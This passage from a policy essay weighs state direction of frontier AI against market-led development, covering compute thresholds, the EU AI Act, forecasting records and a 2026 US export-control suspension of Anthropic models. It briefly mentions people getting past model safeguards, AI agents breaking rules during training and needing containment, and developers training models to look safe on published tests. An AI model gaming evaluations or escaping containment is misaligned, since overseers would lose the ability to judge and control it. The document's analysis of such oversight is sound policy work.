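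The argument is also much weaker against forbidding a known danger. Prices carry information about things people buy and sell, but a model's price doesn't rise just because it has become better at helping someone make a virus. Hayek also accepted that a body of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, though he thought choosing them was itself a problem. Whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen is mostly a scientific question.

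Some knowledge about safety is still local. An engineer may know that a model behaves well in short tests and badly after six hours of work. A rule designed to use this knowledge would state the result the government wants, let companies find the method, and give the engineer a safe way to report what she has seen.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem of timing in 1980. In a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he argued that people can control a technology while it is young, but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they can see the harms, control has become "costly and slow". A city could easily have planned around the car in 1910, but few people then expected traffic jams and smog. By 1960 these problems were well known, but millions of people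 lived in suburbs they could reach only by car.

People who favour markets tend to quote the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, because it implies that early regulators act with little knowledge of a technology's effects, but the second half is a warning against waiting. Collingridge wanted decisions whose mistakes would be easy to correct. According to Genus and Stirling, he recommended keeping several technical options open and moving in small steps. He distrusted projects with long lead times, very large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the space shuttle. A single national AI project would probably have all of these features, but the giant data centers that private companies are building have most of them too.

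Waiting to impose controls is riskier when a company's decision can't be undone. Anthropic could suspend access to two of its models in June 2026 because they ran on servers it controlled, but a company that publishes a model's weights can never get them back. The dilemma is therefore a reason to control irreversible steps early, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model, and to wait longer on the rest.

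### How the EU AI Act aged

The EU's AI Act is the best recent example for sceptics of officials' foresight. The European Commission's April 2021 draft sorted AI by use, placing strict duties on systems that screen job applicants but not on spam filters. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, written by the Brussels think tank Bruegel during the negotiations, called this approach a poor fit for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The draft rules depended on each product having an intended use, but customers can adapt a foundation model to many uses.

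ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, surprised EU legislators with its popularity, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). In June 2023, the Parliament adopted a negotiating position that added layered rules for general-purpose models (European Parliament, *Artificial intelligence act*). Negotiators settled the final version of these rules that December.

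Uuk (2026) argues in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that this history shows the opposite of what sceptics claim. He has an interest in defending the new rules because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which helped shape them, but his dates are useful. The institute and others pointed out the gap in August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the council of member governments, suggested separate treatment for general-purpose AI. France pursued the idea in 2022, and by the end of that year the governments had agreed that providers of such systems should have some duties.

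Outsiders foresaw the problem, and officials acted on their warnings, but slowly. The Commission could not enforce the new rules until August 2026, five years after the first warning. Legislators were also lucky that ChatGPT arrived while the bill was still a draft, because if they had finished in 2021, they would have needed a second law.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as toys, has until 2 August 2028. The regulation's stated reasons are that technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready. Officials had misjudged how long their own preparations would take, which counts against their competence more than their foresight about the technology.

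The Omnibus also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, citing developments since legislators adopted the Act in 2024. This harm wasn't hard to foresee, because in 2019 an app called DeepNude was already turning photographs of clothed women into fake nudes.

But the ban shows how officials can write a rule with little technical foresight. A developer breaks it by selling a system intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards. The text suggests filters, refusal training and limits on use, but lets the developer choose. Officials had to know what the harm was, but not the best way to prevent it.

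### Compute thresholds

The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports above 10²⁶, and state laws in California, New York and Illinois use that same figure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives figures by which one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, one chip would take about 10,000 years to reach 10²⁶.

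Heim and Koessler defend thresholds based on training computation because it tends to rise with a model's abilities and is fairly easy to measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets. More computation also costs more, so a high threshold spares small companies.

The weakness is that developers keep finding ways to do more with less. Suppose efficiency improves threefold a year. A capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁶ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, in three years. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it will need only 10²⁶ ÷ 6³, or about 4.6 × 10²³. Meanwhile the largest training runs get bigger. Heim and Koessler put past growth at about fourfold a year, and the last column of this table assumes that it continues from a run of 10²⁶:

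| Years from now | Same capability, efficiency up threefold a year | Same capability, efficiency up sixfold a year | Largest training run, growing fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 6.4 × 10²⁷ |

The capability drops below even the European threshold after just over two years at the slower rate, or about fifteen months at the faster one.

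The table also shows why people disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. It has to fall every year if a law is meant to catch a fixed danger, such as the ability to help make a virus, but rise if the law is meant to catch only the leading companies. After three years the two thresholds would differ by a factor of more than 1,700, even at the slower rate. Heim and Koessler accept that there are reasons both to raise and to lower the threshold, and that a low one would eventually burden developers with few resources.

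The first regulatory thresholds quickly became outdated. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), no known model had crossed 10²⁶ operations by February 2025, so a rule set at that level did not yet cover any. California's vetoed SB 1047 also required a training cost above $100 million. Winter and Bullock point out that only months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model at the time, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. That figure excludes earlier experiments, but even ten times as much would have been below the bill's threshold.

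Defenders reply that a computation threshold was only meant to be a first filter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) uses computation to determine which developers must examine their models more closely, and the capabilities they find to determine which further safeguards the models need. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to do some testing and paperwork.

This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch too many models, but it doesn't help with a dangerous model below the threshold, which may never be tested. The remedy is to update the threshold or let officials add models individually, and the AI Act allows the Commission to do both. Winter and Bullock recommend leaving such definitions to an agency, which can change them faster than a legislature can. Early versions of SB 1047 did this. They think the bill's sponsors probably added the $100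 million limit to reassure start-ups. This shows the drawback of flexibility, since a start-up can't plan around a definition that officials might change next year.

Even specialists can misjudge what to measure. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to ignore the computing power used after the main training run, since it was usually about 1% of that run's total and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Within months OpenAI released o1, and developers began to put far more computing power into reinforcement learning after the run.

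### Whether anyone else forecasts better

AI experts and skilled forecasters have also misjudged AI progress, which weakens the argument that officials' mistakes are a reason to let markets lead. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) to predict AI progress, and it scored their answers in 2025. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

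The institute also scored forecasts on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. The misses were all in the same direction, which suggests that both groups expected progress to be slower than it was. A single low probability would be weak evidence of this, because unlikely things do happen.

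In another 2025 study, the institute asked experts about biological risk. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most did not expect that ability before 2030, but the institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already had it. Most of the experts were wrong about the date by years, but their estimate of how much the ability would raise the risk could still be useful to a government.

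Companies have made the opposite mistake by predicting progress too early. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. More than a year later, Winter and Bullock reported only that engineers at some frontier laboratories said AI was writing a significant majority of the code for the next generation of systems. Amodei was right about the direction but too early on the date. Companies that need to raise billions of dollars also have a reason to predict fast progress.

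Officials sometimes correctly predict the kind of harm AI will cause. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that frontier models might soon create new national-security risks, including cyberattacks, and called for government testing. Winter and Bullock note that by April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But the usual fear had been that criminals or hostile states would use a model to break into computers. The publicised break-ins of 2026 came from the laboratories' own tests, so a rule aimed only at malicious users would not have covered them.

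Officials don't seem uniquely bad at predicting where the technology is going. Sceptics have a better argument, which is that a government's mistakes can affect every laboratory. If a licensing agency wrongly decides that a method is too dangerous, nobody in the country can use it, whereas if one laboratory bets on the wrong method, its investors lose money and other laboratories carry on. This is a serious objection to directing research, but a weaker one to safety rules, because a laboratory's bad bet can also hurt outsiders.

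Uncertainty about where a technology is going can also be a reason for caution. The strictest form of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until someone proves it safe. Winter and Bullock reject this because every revolutionary technology carries some risk and regulation can do harm too. They add that research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian countries, and that AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. They ultimately rely on the observation that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run, which they admit is a rough guide. It is especially rough for judging the risk of extinction, because no one would survive to observe a technology that had caused it.

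A government that passes no AI laws still has to guess where the technology is going. In the Technology Policy Institute's *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development*, the economist Scott Wallsten argues that American officials already influence who develops AI, and how fast, through export controls, defense contracts and permits for data centers. Different officials make these decisions under different pressures, and he says no one has the tools to judge whether the decisions are coherent as a whole.

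### Rules that need less foresight

Some rules depend less on accurate forecasts. An if-then commitment takes effect only when a defined event occurs. For example, a law could require a developer to secure a model's weights and restrict access before release if the model can help a novice make a dangerous virus. Legislators wouldn't have to know whether the first such model will arrive in 2027 or 2035. The experts whose forecasts about the virology test were off by years could still have written a sensible rule about what to do when a model passed it.

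Officials would have to know which abilities matter, though, and each would need a reliable test. The law would also have to make developers run the tests, or they might avoid looking for those abilities. A statute would be harder to drop than a company's conditional promise, such as the pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped.

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. If Congress adopted a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for three years, it would have to reconsider the number at the end of that period. By then, the same capability would need only 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or fewer. The clause limits how long a bad rule lasts, but it does not address a danger that appears in the second year.

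A useful AI law could lapse because Congress never got round to renewing it. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became law in 2023. Legislators may also renew a power with too little thought. In 2006, Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 Patriot Act surveillance provisions that had been due to expire.

Winter and Bullock propose that governments build capacity before deciding how to use it, a strategy they call radical optionality. They start from the possibility that AI as important as the industrial revolution will arrive within ten years. They think governments will have to oversee it somehow, though nobody knows what it will be able to do, and the necessary institutions take years to build. So they argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation now and spend almost anything on preparing.

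To prepare, the government would mostly gather more information. Developers would report to it confidentially and submit to audits, employees could warn officials about dangers without losing their jobs, and government testers would get more money. The burden on companies could be small. Winter and Bullock say that a reporting rule proposed under Biden would in effect have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

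They argue that a 95% chance of wasting the money would be acceptable, because a 5% chance of making such a huge transition go better is worth so much. Taken alone, that reasoning could justify almost any expensive precaution. They limit it by accepting only the waste of money, and by treating harm to innovation as a real drawback.

One objection is that officials who have a power tend to use it. Winter and Bullock call this giving the government a hammer, and concede that they can't rule out abuse. They reply that powers to collect information are hard to misuse badly, and that Congress and the White House can supervise the agencies. They deliberately left out broader emergency powers, partly because of the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic. They think the government used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against a domestic company in that dispute, which was over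 a contract.

Supervision by the White House does little to restrain a power that the White House itself wants to use. The export restrictions of June 2026 also support the objection, since the government used an existing trade power to restrict an American company's models. But they also show that refusing to pass new AI powers doesn't prevent the government from intervening.

An agency that can only collect information might learn that a model is about to cause a disaster and have to wait for Congress to act. Legislators could give the agency access to information now and let it stop a model only if a judge confirms that a defined trigger has been met, much as Anthropic's draft bill would. That power would be harder to abuse, but it would cover only the dangers legislators had thought to list. If a model threatened a catastrophe in some other way, officials would again have to look for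 an old statute they could stretch to cover it.

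## Whether governments have the expertise, speed and procedures to direct AI

On 12 June 2026 the US government stretched export law in this way, and Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer the same day. That was fast, but a government that directs AI also needs staff who can tell whether a model is dangerous, and a procedure that lets a company learn the reasons for a decision and challenge it.

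### Staff, money and pay

The main public bodies that test or supervise frontier models in the West are CAISI, UK AISI and the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act for the European Commission. CAISI has the least money. Congress gave it $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million by including half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

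Britain's AI Security Institute reports annual funding of £66 million, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. The EU's AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, which cites an official reply to a member of the European Parliament. This table's figures for European funding and pay, and for Britain's total staff, date from 2025 and come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

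| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | About 250 in August 2025; more than 100 technical staff now | More than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit |
| Funding | About $15 million a year | £66 million a year (about $89 million) | €46.5 million (about $55 million) |
| Pay | Ordinary federal scale ends at about $195,000 | Above normal civil service rates | $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed |
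| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | By law since August 2026 |

The EU total overstates how many people supervise frontier models, because the AI Office also promotes AI research and industry. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 more enforcement posts for 2027, including lawyers and paralegals. The posts depend on next year's budget, start with one-year contracts and are open only to EU citizens. Filling them all would bring the office to about 180 people. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued that the compliance and safety units alone need at least 200.

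None of these bodies can match the pay at the top AI companies, where technical staff can earn more than $1 million a year. The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee at CAISI would cost about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing power.

A small agency can still have skilled staff. CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI, and Transformer describes its technical staff as widely thought to be among the strongest in Washington. But CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Chris Fall replaced him that month and resigned during the summer, according to MeriTalk, leaving the head of CAISI's parent agency in temporary charge.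 CAISI has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### Whether expertise follows money and authority

People who want the state to do more reply that governments lack experts because they haven't paid for them or given them anything important to decide. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI could do everything the White House's AI Action Plan asks of it for $84 million a year, roughly the price of one F-35 fighter. The White House has requested $27 million for 2027. A House bill would provide $20 million, although its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs close to $100 million. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the conservative America First Policy Institute, also recommends that legislators raise the centre's funding and protect its work from political turnover.

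The government could expand CAISI using money its parent agency already has. That agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a research account of about $1.1 billion, and the Institute for Progress says managers can reallocate roughly 70% of it. Raising CAISI's funding from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of that flexible money, at the expense of NIST's other laboratories.

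The Commerce Department's export-control bureau wants to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, according to S&P Global (2026). Export enforcement covers much more than AI, but the proposed increase alone is more than twice what a fully equipped CAISI would cost.

Money therefore seems to matter a lot in attracting experts. It's less clear that legal authority does. The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers of the three bodies but has struggled to hire, while UK AISI grew quickly with no regulatory powers. Britain pays more and accepts applicants of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. The EU takes several months to hire someone, and some applicants accept other jobs while they wait.

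Turning UK AISI into a licensing agency could also make it less attractive to researchers, who may prefer testing new models to preparing enforcement cases. A regulator can borrow some expertise from industry, as aviation authorities do when they let a manufacturer's engineers certify parts of an aircraft, but then it depends on the company it is supposed to check.

Legal authority helps governments get access to AI models. A company that disliked CAISI's or UK AISI's findings could stop showing them its models. The EU can now demand access, though it still needs enough staff to use it.

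### What government testers have found

UK AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT. Its work appears in system cards, where developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. Transformer reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found.

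That comparison may be unfair to CAISI, which could have reported weaknesses privately. In June, the administration also stopped it from publishing its assessments, which had been its main way of showing its work. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter to the White House, pointing out that CAISI's published tests of DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid insecure Chinese products (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). People outside the government can't correct an agency's mistakes or learn from its successes if they can't read its findings.

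Companies sometimes fix the problems these bodies find. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had repaired two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent within one business day of CAISI reporting them, and that UK AISI's tests had led it to improve its safeguards against biological misuse. But OpenAI wanted to sell these products anyway. A company delaying or abandoning a model on the advice of government testers would be stronger evidence of their influence.

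Even good testers can't prove that they have found every weakness in a model's safeguards. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, UK AISI, the American government, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past the model's safeguards. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that none of them found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. Shortly after the launch, somebody reported a narrower method.

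### The June 2026 executive order

The White House had little warning in the spring when Anthropic and OpenAI released models that were much better at hacking. It hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. Weeks later, the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to one of the models, Mythos, according to the Institute for Progress. The White House abandoned a draft executive order on 21 May, and President Trump signed an order on 2 June.

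The law firm Ropes & Gray describes how the order works. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government systems, leads the design of a classified test of how well models can hack. The NSA's director decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

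All of this is voluntary. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But that statement applies only to that section and doesn't change officials' powers under other laws.

Putting the NSA in charge gave the government more expertise in hacking than CAISI could offer alone. It also meant the most important standard would be secret, so developers may not know in advance whether their models meet it. The test covers only hacking, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological virus might not count as a covered model.

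### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The ban applied wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Both products used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos had some of the safeguards removed and went to a limited group of customers. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both products for everyone.

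The government mostly gave its reasons afterwards. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, beyond citing laws on technology with intelligence uses. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that an American company had told senior officials about a way past the model's safeguards. The fear was that foreign military or intelligence services could then use the model to find and exploit unknown software flaws.

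In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, answered questions from a House committee. He declined to confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the concern with the White House. S&P Global quotes him as saying the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risk of spreading the model. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

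Transformer gives a different account. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer says these tests had little influence on the outcome, which it attributes to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Both accounts could be true, since officials can have a technical assessment and still decide on other grounds. Publishing the assessment without its sensitive details would help settle the matter.

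Anthropic says the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and contained no details of the security concern. Officials had given it only verbal evidence of a weakness. The company examined a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and found that the technique had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over a weakness this narrow, and argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

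Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to play down the problem, and it wasn't certain that it had seen the right report. But the government could have tested its claim about other models. If GPT-5.5 could do the same things, restricting Fable alone would have done little to stop a foreign intelligence service. If Fable could do much more, officials could have said so without explaining how.

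### The legal authority

The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export, even inside the United States. Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations allow the department to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in countries such as China or Russia.

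Mayer Brown identifies several ways in which this was new:

- The government had previously tried to control a model's weights, but never the model itself.
- It treated using a model over the internet as an export. The department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software wasn't an export if the customer didn't receive the underlying technology, and Congress was considering a bill to extend its powers to remote access.
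- It used a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions six days after the order (Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They asked which tests he had relied on, whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and what would get the restrictions lifted. They also asked whether the department had followed the 2018 Act's steps for identifying an emerging technology, which include consulting other agencies and notifying the public. Kessler later told the committee that there had been no review by other agencies and that the law didn't require one for this kind of letter.

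Companies have limited ways to challenge such a letter. The 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to sue a federal agency for acting arbitrarily. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued anyway, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. Because the government lifted the controls so soon, the case may end without a ruling on that question.

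### What changed before the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Anthropic said the organisations were American and ran or defended critical infrastructure. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown.

According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the right to restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company also added more safeguards.

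It's hard to judge how much safer this made the models. Anthropic had said on the day of the shutdown that it already monitored Fable closely for attempts to bypass its safeguards, so the promise to look for risks may have added little. The promise to cooperate on future models was probably worth more to the government. It gave officials a say in how Anthropic would release its next model, when their original concern had been one weakness in one product.

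OpenAI accepted similar limits without being ordered to. On 26 June, at officials' request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a short-term step towards a wider release. Sam Altman wrote that it wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal", and the company said the government's reviews weren't sustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

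The process in the June order is voluntary on paper, but the officials asking companies to follow it have just shut down a competitor's product. In July a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next laboratory to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the process. A company that stays out now has reason to fear a similar letter.

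### The testing framework since June

Officials finished the voluntary testing framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. They didn't publish it and wouldn't say who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). They also withheld the measures they would use and when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials are holding every laboratory to the same standard.

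In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the design as well as the secrecy. The director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody independent can catch a mistake. The order also contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, although a company that gets a powerful model early can fix its software before its competitors can fix theirs.

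The Federation suggests that federally funded research centres, such as the Lincoln Laboratory at MIT, should check the assessments. These centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. But because the government funds them, they might hesitate to tell the NSA that it was wrong. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would be easier because criteria for early access don't reveal how to attack anything.

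The government has been more open about accidents. In October, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for laboratories whose AI agents break the rules during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices include watching for unexpected activity and confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work. CAISI helped write them, drawing on its experience testing models. The government evidently has people who can give laboratories detailed technical advice, and it can publish that advice when it chooses to.

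### Quick action and arbitrary action

People who favour state direction can find some support in what happened in June. Officials heard about a possible danger, decided that the developer had underestimated it, and got the product off the market. They restored access to defenders of critical infrastructure first and to everyone else a few days later. Customers lost access for less than three weeks. If the danger had been real, an agency that needed six months of hearings would have acted too late.

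Critics describe the same events as rule by private letter. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the administration increasingly makes policy through letters to single companies instead of transparent rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic, which wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, said this order wasn't part of a process that was transparent, fair, clear or based on technical facts. In October the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* made a similar complaint about the White House accord, arguing that it sets out the companies' duties clearly but doesn't specify when, how or on what grounds the government may intervene.

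The critics have the better argument about procedure, because urgency can excuse a missing explanation at first, but not by the eighteenth day. The supporters are right that the state can act quickly, but the public evidence doesn't show that it acted on a real danger. The government hasn't released its assessment, and Anthropic's account makes the weakness sound minor.

A good reason for an emergency shutdown order can disappear within days. Suppose a shutdown costs the company and its customers $25 million a day, and an attack using the model would do $5 billion in damage. If officials think there is a 10% chance of an attack, the expected damage is $500 million, so a three-day shutdown costing $75 million makes sense. If testing during those three days lowers the chance to 0.5%, the expected damage falls to $25 million, far less than the $175 million cost of another week's shutdown. Speed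 and fair procedure conflict much less if the law lets officials issue an order quickly but requires them to justify it again soon afterwards.

### Which faults a statute could fix

Congress could fix many of the faults in June's decision without taking away the power to stop a model. A law could let officials suspend a model for 72 hours on their own authority, after which they would have to give written reasons and then persuade a judge within two weeks. It could also define what evidence counts and require officials to check whether models already on the market can do the same thing. Anthropic's draft bill would involve a judge before the suspension began, which would give the affected company more protection but could delay an urgent suspension by days.

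The worldwide shutdown also resulted partly from the law officials used. Export controls sort people by nationality, but the worry was what the model could do once somebody got past its safeguards. A statute written for AI could have let officials order Anthropic to restrict the model's hacking abilities while leaving it running for a hospital that used it to summarise notes. Anthropic would still have found the order hard to carry out if it couldn't reliably distinguish hacking from ordinary programming.

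As Beier and MacCarthy warned, a new statute wouldn't help much if officials could bypass it with export orders. The 2018 Act already contained a process for consulting agencies and notifying the public, but the Commerce Department decided it didn't have to use that process. Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to restrict a model over this kind of danger.

A better law would not fix every fault, because some come from giving anyone the power to decide. Whoever decides must judge an uncertain danger with incomplete evidence, and a mistake affects every user at once. Officials would also have to keep their exact hacking tests secret, because developers could train their models to look safe on published tests. Even a fair agency would therefore have to ask the public to take some of its results on trust.

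Officials would also continue to pressure companies informally. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, and courts don't review such requests. Written criteria would at least let a company judge whether refusing was likely to lead to an order. Without them, a company's least risky course is to agree to whatever officials want, including things that have nothing to do with safety.

Better testers won't solve this on their own, because the testers weren't making the decision in June. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a law making the head of a stronger CAISI the president's principal adviser on AI risks. That would guarantee the technical staff a hearing, and a fixed term could make it harder to remove their director after four days. But the president could still prefer the advice of a cabinet member or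 a friend in business.

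## Whose interests would guide government decisions

A president who takes a business friend's advice over an AI tester's may serve the friend instead of the public. Public choice economics studies such problems by treating politicians, officials and voters as people who respond to incentives. Its proponents argue that supporters of state direction compare real markets with idealized governments.

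### Why small groups often beat large ones

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them, and that officials design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. A government can do things for companies that they can't do for themselves, such as keeping out competitors. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start since Congress created it in 1938. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, or another organised interest, instead of the public.

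Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why the public puts up with rules that benefit a few companies at its expense. Suppose a rule would be worth $200 million to each of five companies and would cost 250 million adults $4 each. If a $10 million lobbying campaign makes the rule 10 percentage points more likely to pass, the campaign is worth $20 million to each company (10% × $200 million), so any one of them would gain by paying for it alone. Only the companies would lobby, because an adult who spends an hour writing to Congress gives up time worth more than $4, will almost certainly change nothing, and would save the same $4 if other people's letters stopped the rule.

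Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) explains why companies still don't get everything they want. In his model, a politician needs support from both companies and their customers, and favours the companies only until the next concession would lose more support than it gained. A concession that costs each customer $400 would lose the politician more support than one that costs $4, which few would notice. Capture should therefore be worst on details that voters don't follow, such as who chooses a laboratory's evaluator.

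Companies can also find allies who have no money at stake. In 1983 Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after American laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell alcohol illegally while the shops were shut. In AI, people who fear a catastrophe may support the same safety law as a company that expects it to hurt competitors. Opponents of regulation have a similar alliance, between people who sincerely fear losing to China and investors who would profit from fewer rules. The fact that one side has supporters who would profit doesn't settle whether a law is good.

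AI regulation seems especially prone to industry capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites fast innovation, the concentration of resources in a few companies, and officials' need for expert advice from the companies they might regulate.

### What the industry spent on the 2026 elections

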